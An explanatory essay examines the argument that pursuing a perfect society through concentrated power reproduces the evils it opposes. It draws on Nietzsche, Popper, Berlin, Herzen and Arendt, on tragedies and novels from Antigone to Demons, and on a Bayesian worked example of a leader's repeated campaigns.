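# How the pursuit of a perfect society can reproduce the evil it opposes: the argument in tragedy, fiction and political theory

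## What does it mean to say that utopians become what they oppose?

The anti-utopian argument is that trying to build a perfect society through concentrated power tends to produce grave abuses, often the same kind the builders set out to end. Playwrights and novelists have made the argument through stories, and philosophers have defended it as a political thesis. It became prominent in the mid-twentieth century, when the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper and the Oxford historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin wrote against the totalitarian states of their time. Opponents reply that the argument gives comfortable people a reason to leave injustice alone.

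The best-known short expression of the worry is an older one, from Friedrich Nietzsche's *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886): "He who fights with monsters should be careful lest he thereby become a monster." A second sentence adds that if you look long into an abyss, the abyss looks into you. The aphorism is number 146 in a collection of brief sayings, most of which Nietzsche took almost unchanged from a notebook of 1882. He gave no argument for any of them. The sayings on either side of this one are unrelated remarks about women, so the context doesn't explain how the fighter becomes a monster.

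Nietzsche's remark is a warning to people who fight monsters. In all the English translations that the quotation site WIST sets beside the German, the fighter "should" take care. Nietzsche did not predict that everyone who fights monsters will become one, and he did not advise leaving monsters alone. He also did not mention politics or perfect societies. He makes his one substantive point with the word *dabei* ("thereby" or "in the process"), which means that the danger comes from the fighting itself, so having a good cause does not protect the fighter.

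In 1873 Nietzsche wrote a verse that sent one of his own books and one by a friend out into the world to tear "world-dragons" to pieces. By 1882 he had grown suspicious of the taste for such battles. In *The desire for suffering*, a section of *The Gay Science*, he described bored young Europeans who long for some distress to act against, and whose imagination is busy "turning this unhappiness into a monster" so that they can fight it. People may therefore exaggerate an evil before they begin to resemble it.

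### Utopia, blueprint, control and perfection

Thomas More coined the word "utopia" in 1516 for his Latin book about an imaginary island. Its Greek roots mean "no place", but in English it sounds the same as "eutopia", or "good place", a pun More himself pointed out. Here, "utopia" means an imagined society that is perfect or far better than existing ones. Imagining one doesn't commit anyone to anything, and some readers think More meant his island as a satire on England.

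Popper had a narrower target, blueprint utopianism, which fixes a final design for society first and then judges every political act as a step towards it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he meant planning to remodel the whole of society on "a definite plan or blueprint", and he contrasted it with piecemeal reform, which tackles particular evils in limited steps that can be checked and reversed.

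A control project is an attempt to secure a goal by bringing everything that could prevent it under one will. Blueprints and control projects often go together, but either can exist alone. The founder of a commune may draw up a complete plan for how people will live there and then ask for volunteers. A security ministry with no ideal society in mind may try to control everything in a country so that a certain kind of attack never happens again.

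"Perfectionism" here means the aim of making a society perfect, but philosophers use the word differently. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism* (2021) uses it for an ethical theory on which certain things, such as knowledge, moral virtue and the achievement of difficult goals, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Political philosophers extend the name to the view that the state should promote good lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) lists Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza and Marx among the perfectionists, and explains that a perfectionist can accept many different good ways of living and can even doubt that any life is strictly perfect. The anti-utopian argument does not apply to a minister who subsidises opera because she thinks it improves people, although she is a perfectionist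 in this philosophical sense.

### The argument in five steps

Writers on the subject rarely set out the whole argument in order. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Nobody can reach the goal. People want incompatible things, and a society that fully satisfied some of them would fail others.
2. The pursuers value the goal without limit, so that, as Berlin argued, no price seems too high for it.
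3. Pursuing the goal calls for concentrated power, which was Popper's main concern, because a design for the whole of society fails if enough people may decline their part in it.
4. The power and the means change the pursuer and the movement. Leaders lose the habit of hearing criticism, and colleagues who are good at force and deceit rise.
5. The result matches or exceeds the evil that the pursuers set out to end.

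Popper assumed the impossibility when he explained why such schemes attract intellectuals. In a passage that the blogger DBx (2020) quotes from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he attributed their appeal to dissatisfaction with a world that "does not, and cannot, live up to our moral ideals". He gives no argument in the passage for the claim that the world cannot do so, although the claim needs one.

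An impossible goal does little harm by itself. Amateur mathematicians spent centuries trying to square the circle and hurt nobody. The danger begins when people also value the goal without limit, because they can never achieve it and no sacrifice for it would count as too great. Power lets them impose those sacrifices on others. The change in the pursuers matters because it removes the last check on the project, their own ability to see that it has gone wrong and say so.

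A defender of utopian politics can therefore resist the argument in several ways. She may treat the ideal society as something to work toward, worth a good deal but not every sacrifice. She may hold that persuasion can achieve what others seek power to do. She may also accept all the dangers but deny that the outcome is as bad as the original evil, which depends on the evidence in each case.

To say that utopians become what they oppose can mean that they commit the same kind of wrong or that they cause as much harm. Robespierre is an example of the first. He asked the French assembly in 1791 to abolish the death penalty, then helped to direct the mass executions of the Terror. A government that abolishes serfdom and then causes a famine has not restored serfdom, but it may have done more harm than the landlords did. Novelists mostly prefer to write about people who commit the wrong they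 opposed, because it makes a better story. For anyone deciding whether to support a movement, the amount of harm matters at least as much.

### Always, usually, or worst when it fails

People who make the argument also differ in how much they claim. The strongest version is that such projects always end this way, and Popper sometimes wrote as if he believed it. He said that the followers of the romantic dream of a beautiful world may mean well and hope to turn the earth into heaven, but that the dream "only succeeds in making it a hell" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2014). He also wrote that efforts to make other people happy lead "invariably" to imposing our own higher values on them. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the weaker word "tends" when it summarises his argument about dictatorship.

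Scholars more commonly hold a weaker version, that utopian projects tend to end badly. *The Triple Confusion of Utopia* (*Diogenes*, 2006) starts from the premise that utopias "have often led to destruction and savagery" and asks, "Why do we bring on ourselves the evil that we abhor?" The third version is that most utopian projects may have little effect, but the ones that go wrong include the worst things governments have ever done.

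A single peaceful utopia refutes the claim that utopians always become what they oppose, and there have been many. The Harmony Society, a group of German pietists in Pennsylvania, put all their goods in common in 1805 and lasted until 1905. When the anthropologist Richard Sosis examined 200 American communes of the nineteenth century, he found that most of the secular ones had simply broken up within eight years. A defender of the claim can answer that it concerns only projects that hold power over people who want no part of them, which these communities never did. That reply is fair, but it shifts much of the blame from the pursuit of a perfect society to the power held over unwilling people.

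Showing that utopian projects *tend* to end in abuse requires counting the harmless ones as well as the disasters, then comparing the rate of abuse with that of other political movements. Testing the claim about severity requires starting from the worst atrocities and counting how many of the perpetrators were pursuing a perfect society.

The severity claim can be true even if the claim about tendency is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that 97 out of 100 utopian movements dissolve without hurting anyone, while the other 3 each seize a state and kill a million people, and that 30 out of 100 ordinary reform movements set off riots in which 100 people die. The reform movements do harm ten times as often, but the utopian movements cause an average of 30,000 deaths each, compared with 30 for the reform movements. Someone who believed these figures would have no reason to expect a given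 utopian movement to turn murderous, but would still have a strong reason to keep all utopian movements away from unchecked power.

### The tragic idealist and the hypocrite

Critics call this pattern tragic, meaning more than sad. Three terms from Aristotle's analysis of tragic plots in the *Poetics*, written around 350 BC, fit it. *Hamartia* is the error that brings the hero down, reversal is the turn of fortune that follows from it, and recognition is the moment when the hero understands what has happened. The glosses in Internet Shakespeare Editions' *King Lear* give a stark example of reversal from the end of the play, when the Duke of Albany calls on the gods to protect Cordelia just before her father walks in carrying her body.

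Aristotle wanted a tragic hero who is neither a saint nor a villain, and whose misfortune comes from a mistake rather than wickedness. The utopian's mistake is to treat an ideal as fully achievable and worth any sacrifice. The reversal comes when the measures meant to bring about the good society produce its opposite. In politics, recognition of the mistake is the least dependable part of the tragic pattern. A ruler may die convinced that the next campaign would have succeeded, and only the survivors may understand what went wrong.

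Aristotle required only that a fairly decent person make an error. The anti-utopian argument adds that the error grows out of the person's good qualities. Compassion makes present suffering intolerable and delay look like complicity. Courage and loyalty keep the person going after someone more timid would have given up. "One is punished best for one's virtues," Nietzsche wrote in the same collection of sayings, where he also warned that "sympathy for all" would be tyranny towards one's neighbour.

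Hypocrites differ from tragic idealists in that they never believed in the goal. They wanted office or money and used the promise of a perfect society to get it. Both may sign the same orders, but they call for different precautions. Exposing leaders' private lives and choosing people of proven sincerity helps against hypocrites. Against tragic idealists, those measures are useless or worse, because their sincerity is real and is part of what drives the harm. Hypocrites may also be content to stop once they have what they wanted, whereas idealists have reason to continue as long as society is imperfect.

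Actual leaders are seldom pure examples of either. Nietzsche described people in between, such as the "great man" who is only "the play-actor of his own ideal", and he saw in some lying an innocence that is "the sign of good faith in a cause". A revolutionary who falsifies a harvest report to protect the revolution deceives the public but isn't a hypocrite about the goal. Movements are also mixed, because success attracts careerists. Defenders of utopia can therefore respond to any particular atrocity by saying that the cynics had taken over by then. They may sometimes be right, and private motives are hard to establish. But the tragic version of the argument depends on cases in which the people giving the orders still believed in the goal.

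### Making a perfect society and ending all evil

So far the goal has been a perfect society, but some of the people the argument concerns want to get rid of evil, which sounds more modest. A perfect society would contain no evil, but getting rid of evil would not be enough to make a society perfect. For example, a town could be free of cruelty and still be poor and dull.

Popper held that governments should work to reduce misery and leave the pursuit of happiness to individuals. He argued that people can agree that war, disease and unemployment are bad far more easily than they can agree on what an ideal life contains, and that a definite evil gives policy a clearer target. This is the main reason to think that fighting evils is safer than trying to create a perfect society.

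Fighting evil stops being safer than building a perfect society once the aim is to end *all* evil. Anyone can do wrong, so someone who must guarantee that no wrong ever occurs has to control everyone, even without a blueprint for society. The builder of a perfect society also ends up controlling people, because he needs them to fit his design. The negative aim has further problems of its own. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler whose only duty was to minimise suffering ought to kill the whole human race painlessly, if he had the means. A campaign against evil also starts with enemies, whereas a builder may not have any until people refuse to cooperate.

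Popper shared the hope of ending at least one great evil. At the start of his lecture *Utopia and Violence*, he counted himself among those who want to reduce violence and, "if possible", to eliminate it from human life. That condition allows him to stop when reducing violence further would require too great a sacrifice. Someone who drops it has a goal without a limit, even if the goal is only to end something bad.

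## How do classic tragedies and novels tell this story?

Playwrights and novelists told versions of this story long before Popper made it a political thesis. Five of their characters suit the argument especially well: Creon in Sophocles' *Antigone*, the Marquis of Posa in Schiller's *Don Carlos*, Captain Ahab in Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor and Shigalyov. Only Dostoevsky's characters have a plan for all of society. Creon and Ahab each want to defeat a particular enemy, and Posa wants to free a country.

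### Creon and the safety of Thebes

Sophocles wrote *Antigone* around 441 BC. When the play opens, two brothers have killed each other in a war over the throne of Thebes, and their uncle Creon has taken power. He gives an honourable burial to the brother who defended the city. The other, Polynices, had brought a foreign army to burn it, and Creon decrees that his corpse must be left for dogs and birds to eat. Anyone who buries it will die. Antigone, the dead men's sister, covers the body with earth and tells Creon that she was obeying the gods. Although she is engaged to his son Haemon, Creon orders his men to wall her up alive in a cave.

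Creon's goal of keeping Thebes safe is respectable, since the city has only just survived an attack. In his first speech he compares the city to a ship and says that people can make friends only while it sails upright. It is sensible to think that other good things depend on the city's safety, but Creon wrongly concludes that nothing else is good. He then sees all opposition as an attack on the city. He takes Antigone's piety for insolence and decides that the prophet Tiresias, who comes to warn him, must have taken a bribe. Haemon reports that ordinary Thebans pity Antigone and argues that a city belonging to one man is not a city. Creon, who began by putting Thebes above every private attachment, now fails to distinguish the city from himself and answers that it does belong to its ruler.

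The turn comes when Tiresias reports that birds and dogs have carried scraps of the corpse to the altars and that the gods have stopped accepting the city's sacrifices. The decree that was supposed to protect Thebes has polluted it. Creon gives way, but he buries Polynices before he goes to the cave, and by then Antigone has hanged herself. Haemon kills himself beside her, and Creon's wife kills herself when she hears. Creon now fully recognizes what he has done. He enters with his son's body and blames his own errors, using a word from the same root as *hamartia*, and the chorus tells him that he has seen what is right too late.

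The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, lecturing in the 1820s, saw the conflict between Creon and Antigone as a collision of two legitimate powers, the law of the state and the duties of family. He refused to call Creon a tyrant and thought each character was right to defend one power but wrong to deny the other. Each is also bound by the power they attack. Antigone, a king's daughter, owes obedience to the ruler, and Creon, a father and husband, ought to respect ties of blood. So each is ruined by a power that is part of their own life. Hegel found the ending satisfying because it does away with their one-sidedness and shows the audience that both powers have a place in a larger order.

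Martha Nussbaum, in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), thinks Creon has arranged his values so that he will never face a conflict. If the city's welfare is all that counts, no choice can be painful, because nothing he gives up for it has any value. He redefines "good", "just" and "friend" until each means "useful to Thebes". Nussbaum thinks Antigone simplifies too, by recognizing only her obligations to the family dead. But she rates Antigone higher than Creon, partly because Antigone's project doesn't require her to abuse anyone else.

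Hegel and Nussbaum both find Creon and Antigone too narrow, but they disagree about the cure. Hegel expected a well-ordered state to reconcile the claims of family and law, whereas Nussbaum suspects that the hope of removing the conflict is a more sophisticated form of Creon's wish. She prefers the advice Haemon gives his father, Creon, that trees which bend in a flood keep their branches while stiff ones are uprooted. Her reading is more useful to the anti-utopian argument because it applies to anyone who has a single measure of value. Hegel's reading is still a needed correction, because Creon was right that a city needs defending, and a ruler who cared only for the family dead would have been dangerous too.

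### Posa and the friend he uses

Friedrich Schiller published the first complete version of *Don Carlos* in 1787, two years before the French Revolution. He set it at the court of Philip II of Spain, who is about to send an army to crush unrest in the Netherlands. Philip has married Elisabeth of Valois, a French princess once promised to his son Carlos, and Carlos still loves her. In *Great Emotions — Great Criminals?*, Janz (2005) explains that the king has two reasons to fear his son, who is both a rival for Elisabeth and an heir who might overthrow him. The Marquis of Posa, Carlos's friend since boyhood, arrives from Brussels. He believes in religious toleration and freedom of thought, and he wants Carlos to rescue the Netherlands.

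In Schiller's *Don Carlos Infante of Spain* (translated by Flora Kimmich, 2018), Carlos, lonely and close to despair, falls into the arms of his friend Posa. Posa replies that he has not come as Carlos's childhood playmate: "A delegate of all humanity / Embraces you in me."

In the third act King Philip, who trusts nobody at court, sends for Posa and hears him plead for freedom of thought. Philip doesn't grant it, but he likes Posa and makes him his confidant. Posa now has the trust of both father and son, and Calvin Thomas describes how he uses it in *The Life and Works of Friedrich Schiller* (1901). Posa plans for Carlos to lead a revolt but conceals from him his new standing with the king. He asks for Carlos's letter case without saying why, hands it to Philip and obtains a warrant for the prince's arrest. When Carlos suspects betrayal and turns to a lady of the court, Posa draws a dagger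 on her and then arrests his friend. Finally he writes a letter incriminating himself to shift suspicion from Carlos. He is explaining all this to Carlos in prison when the king's assassin shoots him. Philip later hands Carlos over to the Inquisition.

According to Friedl (2024), in *Im Rhythmus der Affekte*, Schiller's portrait of the court attacks spying, intrigue and arbitrary rule, among other evils. Posa ends up using the court's methods on his closest friend, Carlos, and barely recognises it. When he tells the queen that he is about to sacrifice himself, he is taken aback by her answer that he has thirsted for such a deed and has only been courting admiration. He admits to Carlos only that he was "beguiled by false delicacy" (Thomas's translation).

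Critics found Posa's behaviour baffling, and in 1788 Schiller defended it in twelve *Letters on Don Carlos*. In a passage Friedl quotes, he says the play is unified by an enthusiastic design for the happiest condition human society can reach, and by the clash between that design and passion. Schiller never meant Posa to be an ideal friend. In Thomas's summary of the defence, Posa sees Carlos as an indispensable tool for his political plans.

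In the eleventh letter, Schiller writes that the purest and least selfish person, out of devotion to his own idea of virtue and of the happiness he hopes to create, is often liable to treat individuals as arbitrarily as the most selfish despot does. Schiller's reason is that both are striving for something inside themselves. The despot bends other people to serve his own interests and the idealist bends them to match a picture in his mind, so both collide with other people's freedom. Schiller then challenges his reader to name a founder of an order, or a whole brotherhood, whose noble aims had kept it free of secrecy, violence and love of power. He advises people to trust their immediate sense of right and wrong over general ideas they have constructed for themselves.

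Schiller had in mind the recent example of the Illuminati, a secret society devoted to Enlightenment ideas that had collapsed after the Bavarian government banned it in the mid-1780s. Hans-Jürgen Schings reads the *Letters* as Schiller's contribution to the quarrel over that society, according to Napoli's *El proyecto formativo de Schiller en las Briefe über "Don Carlos"* (2017). Napoli also reports that modern critics disagree about Posa. Some condemn him as a traitor or a fanatic of reason like Robespierre, some defend him, and others fall in between.

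The English scholar John Guthrie (2018), in his *Introduction* to Kimmich's translation, denies that Posa's aims are "intrinsically flawed" or too abstract. He attributes Posa's failure to circumstances, human weakness and too heavy a reliance on feeling and intuition, which makes Posa an easy target for his enemies. Matthias Luserke-Jaqui, another critic whom Napoli cites, says almost the reverse, that Posa fails because he follows his reason and ignores his heart. Both may be describing *Schwärmerei*, a passionate attachment to an idea. In the *Letters*, Schiller contrasts it with love, which acts for the sake of its object. He writes that we may choose our heroes from the enthusiasts, but that a friend must be someone who loves.

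The text largely supports Guthrie's account of why the plan fails. Thomas points out that Posa had won the king's confidence and might have achieved everything with patience and tact, so nothing forced him into the double game. The Grand Inquisitor of Spain reveals in the last act that his spies had known about Posa from the start, so even an honest Posa would probably have failed. But Schiller's charge is that Posa had no right to deceive his friend, and that would be true even if Carlos had reached Brussels and freed the Netherlands.

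### Ahab and the whale

In Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851), a white sperm whale has bitten off the leg of Ahab, captain of the whaling ship *Pequod*. The owners and crew expect a commercial voyage. Once at sea, Ahab tells the men that they have signed on to hunt this one whale round the world, and he gets them to swear to it. Ishmael, the narrator, shouts along with the rest and later recalls that "Ahab's quenchless feud seemed mine."

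Chapter 41 describes how Ahab, over months of pain and delirium after his injury, came to blame the whale for everything that torments human beings, until he saw all evil "visibly personified, and made practically assailable in Moby Dick". Most suffering has no single source, so a person who rages at it has nothing to attack. By blaming all of it on one animal, Ahab gives himself a target he can harpoon. He also removes any limit on what he may sacrifice for the hunt, because if killing the whale would end all evil, it would be worth losing the ship.

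In *Moby-Dick*, the first mate, Starbuck, objects that the whale is a dumb animal that struck from instinct. Ahab replies that he will wreak his hate on the whale whether it is the source of the malice or only the agent of something behind it, so he doesn't really need his theory of evil to be true. He reflects, "All my means are sane, my motive and my object mad." He knows that the crew could lawfully refuse to obey a captain who uses the voyage for his own purposes, so he keeps them hunting ordinary whales to keep their loyalty.

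By the end Ahab has become more frightening than the whale. He tempers a harpoon in the blood of his three harpooneers and baptises it in the devil's name. The captain of another ship begs him to help search for a missing boat carrying the captain's young son, but Ahab refuses because he would lose time. He comes close to recognising his error the day before the final chase, when he weeps over his forty years at sea and calls himself an old fool. Starbuck pleads with him to turn for home. But Ahab decides that some power outside him is driving him on, which lets him regret what he has lost without giving up the hunt. The whale sinks the ship, the harpoon line catches Ahab round the neck, and everyone but Ishmael dies.

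Melville's Ahab belongs with the people who want to end all evil, though he has no plan for a better world. Melville adds that such people may begin to go wrong by deciding that evil is in one place. A ruler who blames a country's misfortunes on a single class or religion reasons as Ahab does, but targets people instead of a whale.

### The Grand Inquisitor and the burden of freedom

In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan tells his brother Alyosha the story of the Grand Inquisitor, shortly after asking him whether universal happiness would be worth the torture of one child. In the story, Christ returns in sixteenth-century Seville, the day after the Inquisition has burned almost a hundred heretics. The crowd recognises him, and the Inquisitor has him arrested. That night the Inquisitor visits Christ in his cell and explains why he must burn him too.

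The Inquisitor's goal is human happiness. In the Gospels, the devil tempts Christ to turn stones into bread, to prove himself by a miracle, and to rule all the kingdoms of the world. Christ refused because he wanted people to follow him freely. The Inquisitor thinks this was cruel, because only a few strong people can live with freedom of conscience. The rest are weak and hungry, and having to decide for themselves what is good torments them. The Church, he says, has corrected Christ's work by giving people bread and certainty, and even permitting them to sin, in return for their freedom. Hundreds of millions will be as happy as children. Only the hundred thousand or so who rule them will be unhappy, because they keep the secret that there is nothing beyond the grave.

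The Grand Inquisitor's error lies in his pity. He feels sorry for human beings because they are weak, then builds a system that keeps them weak. Alyosha protests that no such person exists and that real inquisitors simply want power and property. Ivan replies by distinguishing the tragic idealist from the hypocrite. He asks Alyosha to imagine that, among all those who want only material gain, there was one man who had starved himself in the desert and loved humanity all his life, but then concluded that most people could never bear freedom. Ivan says that one such man at the head of the movement would be enough to make a tragedy.

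Christ says nothing throughout, and at the end he kisses the old man on the lips. The Inquisitor shudders, opens the door and tells him to go and never come back. Ivan adds that the kiss burns in the Inquisitor's heart, but the old man keeps to his idea and carries on running his system even though he feels what is wrong with it.

Dostoevsky meant the story partly as an attack on the Catholic Church and on socialism, and he was unfair to both. The Inquisitor is right that hungry people need bread before they need arguments about conscience. But a reformer can feed them without taking their freedom in return. The Inquisitor assumes that they must choose between bread and freedom, and he never lets them say which they would prefer.

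### Shigalyov's conclusion

Dostoevsky had already written a comic version of the same reasoning in *Demons* (1872). He based the novel partly on an 1869 murder, in which the revolutionary Sergei Nechaev and his followers killed a student who was a former member of their group. In one scene, a gloomy theorist called Shigalyov offers to present his system for the future organisation of society to a meeting of would-be revolutionaries in a provincial town, which will take at least ten evenings. He warns them that he has become entangled in his own data, because he started from unlimited freedom and arrived at unlimited despotism, but he insists that there can be no other solution.

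Another guest who has read the manuscript summarises it. One tenth of humanity will have complete freedom and unlimited power over the other nine tenths, who will lose their individuality and become something like a herd. After several generations of re-education they will regain a primitive innocence and live in a sort of paradise, although they will have to work.

Dostoevsky leaves out the steps of Shigalyov's argument as part of the joke, but they are not hard to supply. If everyone is entirely free, people will interfere with one another, and the strong will dominate the weak. Securing freedom permanently, like guaranteeing that nobody ever does wrong, therefore takes an authority that controls everyone, and only that authority ends up free. The argument's weak point is its demand for *unlimited* freedom. Shigalyov never considers the limited freedom that ordinary liberal governments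 settle for, in which each person gives up some freedom so that others can have theirs.

Shigalyov's recognition is odd because he sees the contradiction before anybody has acted on it, announces it to a room full of people and despairs, yet won't give up the premise. Later, when the group prepares to murder one of its members, he walks away because the killing conflicts with his programme, but he doesn't try to warn the victim. Pyotr Verkhovensky, who organises the murder, praises Shigalyov's system with delight and admits in the same conversation that he is a scoundrel and no socialist. Dostoevsky thus separates the honest theorist, who harms nobody with his own hands, from the cynic, who finds the theory very useful.

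### Arendt on pity and absolute goodness

Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist who had fled the Nazis, drew on Dostoevsky's Inquisitor in *On Revolution* (1963) to explain why the French revolutionaries began by demanding liberty and ended with the Terror. She argued that the misery of the Paris poor had overwhelmed the revolutionaries' original aim, and that men like Robespierre made pity the highest political virtue.

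Arendt distinguishes compassion from pity. In her sense, compassion is a response to the suffering of one particular person. A compassionate person says little and helps directly, and her example is Christ, who listens to the Inquisitor and kisses him. Pity is felt from a distance for a multitude. The Inquisitor talks at great length about the suffering millions but never names one of them. Because their suffering has no end, pity has no natural limit, and a leader full of it may dismiss law and persuasion as too slow. Arendt writes that pity has shown "a greater capacity for cruelty than cruelty itself", and quotes a petition from revolutionary Paris that urged the national assembly to be inhuman out of love for humanity. She recommends solidarity instead, a settled commitment to common interests that does not depend on strong feeling.

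She takes her other example from *Billy Budd*, the short novel that Melville left unfinished when he died in 1891. The British navy has forced Billy, a young sailor of perfect innocence, off a merchant ship called the *Rights-of-Man*. Claggart, a petty officer who hates him without good reason, falsely accuses him of plotting mutiny. Billy has a stammer and cannot speak in his own defence, so he hits Claggart and kills him. Captain Vere knows that Billy is innocent of the plot and cries, "Struck dead by an angel of God! Yet the angel must hang!" He then persuades a hurried court to convict Billy.

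Arendt reads *Billy Budd* as Melville's reply to the French Revolution and its faith in natural goodness. In her view, an absolutely good person cannot argue or compromise, so he can only respond to evil with violence, which is as destructive to a community as the evil was. Lasting institutions need something less pure, which she calls virtue and finds in Captain Vere, who punishes violence even when an innocent man commits it.

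*Billy Budd* supports Arendt's argument less well than the Grand Inquisitor does. Billy has no political aim and feels no pity for the masses. He accidentally kills one man, whose lie about him would have provoked almost anyone. Many critics also think Vere is the one in the wrong. The ship's surgeon and other officers believe the case should wait for the admiral, but Vere overrides them because he fears another mutiny. On that reading, the story is about a commander who lets the safety of his ship settle every question, much as Creon does with the safety of his city. This objection does not refute Arendt's account of pity, but her account competes with other explanations of the Terror, including foreign invasion and civil war.

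### Whether a plot can count as evidence

All of these stories are open to the same objection, which is that the author decides what happens. Creon arrives too late because Sophocles wanted him to, and another playwright could have let him arrive in time. Euripides apparently did something similar in his own *Antigone*, which is lost. An ancient note on Sophocles' play reports that Euripides' Antigone married Haemon and had a child. Novelists don't always punish people who dream of a perfect society, either. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), one of the best-selling American novels of its century, a man wakes up in the year 2000 to find that the nation has abolished poverty peacefully. If *Demons* is evidence against utopian politics, Bellamy's novel should count as evidence for it. Tragedians also have a professional reason to choose disasters, so even a complete survey of tragedies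 would not show how often real projects fail.

The objection is correct about frequency and outcomes, but Aristotle had a partial answer to it. He wrote in the *Poetics* that a poet, unlike a historian, shows the kind of thing a certain sort of person would probably or necessarily do. The author picks the starting point and the ending, but the audience can judge whether each step follows from the one before. If it does, the story shows how a decent person *could* come to commit atrocities, which matters when people assume that only the wicked do.

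Some of the five stories meet that standard better than others. Creon's decline is convincing because each of his replies makes sense to someone who holds his view of the city. Posa's decline is less convincing. Friedl argues that Schiller disregarded probability and relied on strong emotion and rhetoric to make the audience overlook the gaps. Thomas accepts only part of the explanation in the *Letters*, because he finds nothing in the first three acts that prepares for Posa's conduct in the fourth. The comparison with a despot is a good argument, but Schiller published it after the play, and the plot does little to support it. Melville describes Ahab as mad, which limits what a sane reformer can learn from him. The Inquisitor and Shigalyov mostly talk, and Dostoevsky never shows either system in operation, so their speeches need the same scrutiny as any other political argument.

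Fiction shows better than most historical records how the steps look to the people taking them. Leaders who have ordered terrible things tend to leave behind decrees, speeches and self-serving memoirs. A playwright can show the audience a mistake while it still looks reasonable. Many people who watch *Antigone* agree with much of Creon's first speech, and some still agree with him when he refuses to bend the law for a member of his own family. They have to notice for themselves when they stop agreeing with him.

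## Why would a perfect goal seem to justify any means?

Ahab is willing to lose his ship because he believes killing the whale would end all evil. Isaiah Berlin thought twentieth-century revolutionaries had reasoned the same way about sacrificing whole populations. He set out their reasoning in "The Pursuit of the Ideal", an address that The New York Review of Books published in March 1988. If someone really believes a final solution to society's problems is possible, he wrote, then "surely no cost would be too high to obtain it", because it would make people just, happy, creative and harmonious for ever.

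The argument depends mainly on the promise that the perfect society will last "for ever". Any massacre kills a finite number of people, whereas a permanent solution would benefit every later generation, so the benefits must eventually outweigh the deaths. Berlin's imagined leader also claims to know the only path to the goal, so he can dismiss objections. In his view, people who think another policy would make them happier are mistaken about what they need, and people who resist are ignorant or malicious, so he must break their resistance. Berlin attributed this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, and compared it to thinking that one may break any number of eggs to make such an omelette.

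The belief also makes the loss of freedom look smaller. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, which The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* quotes at length, Berlin argued that people value the freedom to choose because they have to give up some good things to get others. In a perfect society they would never face such a choice, so the freedom would stop mattering. Any method of getting there would then "seem fully justified", however much freedom it took away, because the leader would be weighing an enormous gain against the loss of something people would soon no longer need.

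Berlin himself thought a final solution was impossible, because some real values exclude others. Even someone who thinks it possible can't conclude that every sacrifice is justified without also assuming that the goal has unlimited worth, that there is no less harmful way to reach it, and that the sacrifices will bring it closer. Someone who expects the perfect society to arrive anyway, for example, doesn't make the last assumption and so has no reason to kill for it. The American philosopher John Dewey accused Trotsky of taking that assumption for granted.

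### Herzen's trap

Berlin found an answer to this reasoning in *From the Other Shore*, the Russian radical Alexander Herzen's book about the failed revolutions of 1848. In a passage that Berlin quotes, Herzen compares progress to Moloch, a god who demands human sacrifice. Moloch moves further away as the workers approach, and consoles them by saying that everything will be beautiful after they are dead. An infinitely remote end, Herzen wrote, "is not an end, but, if you like, a trap". A real end has to be nearer, and should at least include "the labourer's wage, or pleasure in the work done".

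Herzen's complaint is partly about fairness, since the people who make the sacrifices never benefit from them. It is also about evidence. Everyone can check whether a government has delivered the bread it promised by autumn, but no failure along the way can prove it wrong about harmony at the end of history. It can therefore always ask for one more sacrifice.

Berlin commented that the deaths are certain while the ideal remains unrealised, and that the habit of sacrificing people grows. He didn't rule out all sacrifice, and thought coercion for a short-term goal might be justified if people were desperate enough. Herzen was not a pacifist either. The speaker in his book who protests against sacrificing the living to progress also predicts a revolution in which the innocent and the guilty will die together.

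### A leader who learns from failure

A sensible leader might escape the trap by noticing that his efforts keep failing, and a worked example shows how far that helps. Suppose that each of his campaigns to reach a perfect society kills 10,000 people. At the start he thinks there is a 50% chance that the goal is reachable, and he lowers his estimate of that chance after every failure. If the goal is reachable, each campaign has a 1% chance of achieving it. He launches another campaign whenever its expected benefit outweighs the deaths it would cause.

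After *n* failures, the probability that the goal is reachable is, by Bayes' rule,

p(n) = 0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 1).

If reaching the goal is worth as much as saving *V* lives, he launches another campaign as long as

0.01 × p(n) × V > 10,000.

Putting the two together, he continues as long as

n < ln(V / 1,000,000 − 1) / 0.01005,

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.01005 is −ln 0.99. For a goal worth 10 million lives the right-hand side is 218.6. He therefore launches a campaign after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 218 failures, which makes 219 campaigns.

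| Worth of the goal | Campaigns before he gives up | Deaths if the goal is unreachable | Chance he then gives the goal of being reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million lives | 219 | 2.19 million | just under 10% |
| 1 billion lives | 688 | 6.88 million | just under 0.1% |
| Unlimited | he never gives up | no limit | never reaches zero |

Pursuing an unreachable goal always leads to the maximum number of deaths, because only success can end the campaigns early. If the goal worth a billion lives is reachable, the leader will on average reach it or give up after about 100 campaigns and a million deaths. If it is unreachable, he will kill nearly seven times as many people and achieve nothing.

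His arithmetic is correct, given his beliefs. Each failure makes the next campaign less promising, so once a campaign isn't worth launching, no later one will be either. He also ignores deaths he can no longer prevent, as economists advise. Before he starts, the plan even looks attractive, because a 44% or so chance of reaching a goal worth 10 million lives gives an expected gain of 4.4 million lives, against an expected loss of 1.5 million.

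Making the goal a hundred times more valuable only about triples the number of campaigns, because repeated failure is strong evidence that the goal is unreachable. A leader who greatly exaggerates the worth of his goal will therefore stop eventually, if he is honest about the results. But a leader who thinks its worth is unlimited would launch another campaign even after 2,000 failures and 20 million deaths, when he would put the chance that the goal is reachable at about one in 500 million.

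Actual leaders are likely to do worse than this hypothetical leader. He recognizes every failure, whereas a leader who blames saboteurs learns nothing from it. He also knows how much harm each attempt does. With Popper's piecemeal reform, learning each lesson would do much less harm.

### Fanaticism in decision theory

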